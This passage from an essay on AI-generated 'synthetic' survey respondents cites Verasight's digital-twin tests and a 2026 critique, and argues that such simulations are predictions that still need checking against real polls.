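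One reply is that simulation is a different task from measurement. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes synthetic samples as "predictions, not measurements", after tests in which its best system recovered overall partisan opinion on a few prominent questions and failed on almost everything else. Verasight has the same commercial interest here as in its election comparison, but the distinction holds regardless, since election forecasters also predict results without claiming to have counted votes. *AI polls are fake polls* (2026) argues that synthetic samples cannot replace polls, but accepts that some techniques can reproduce overall survey results quickly and cheaply.

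This reply allows researchers to use simulation for planning and forecasting, but they can only establish how accurate a prediction is by polling people. They have to keep polling, because opinions change after events that are not in any model's training data.
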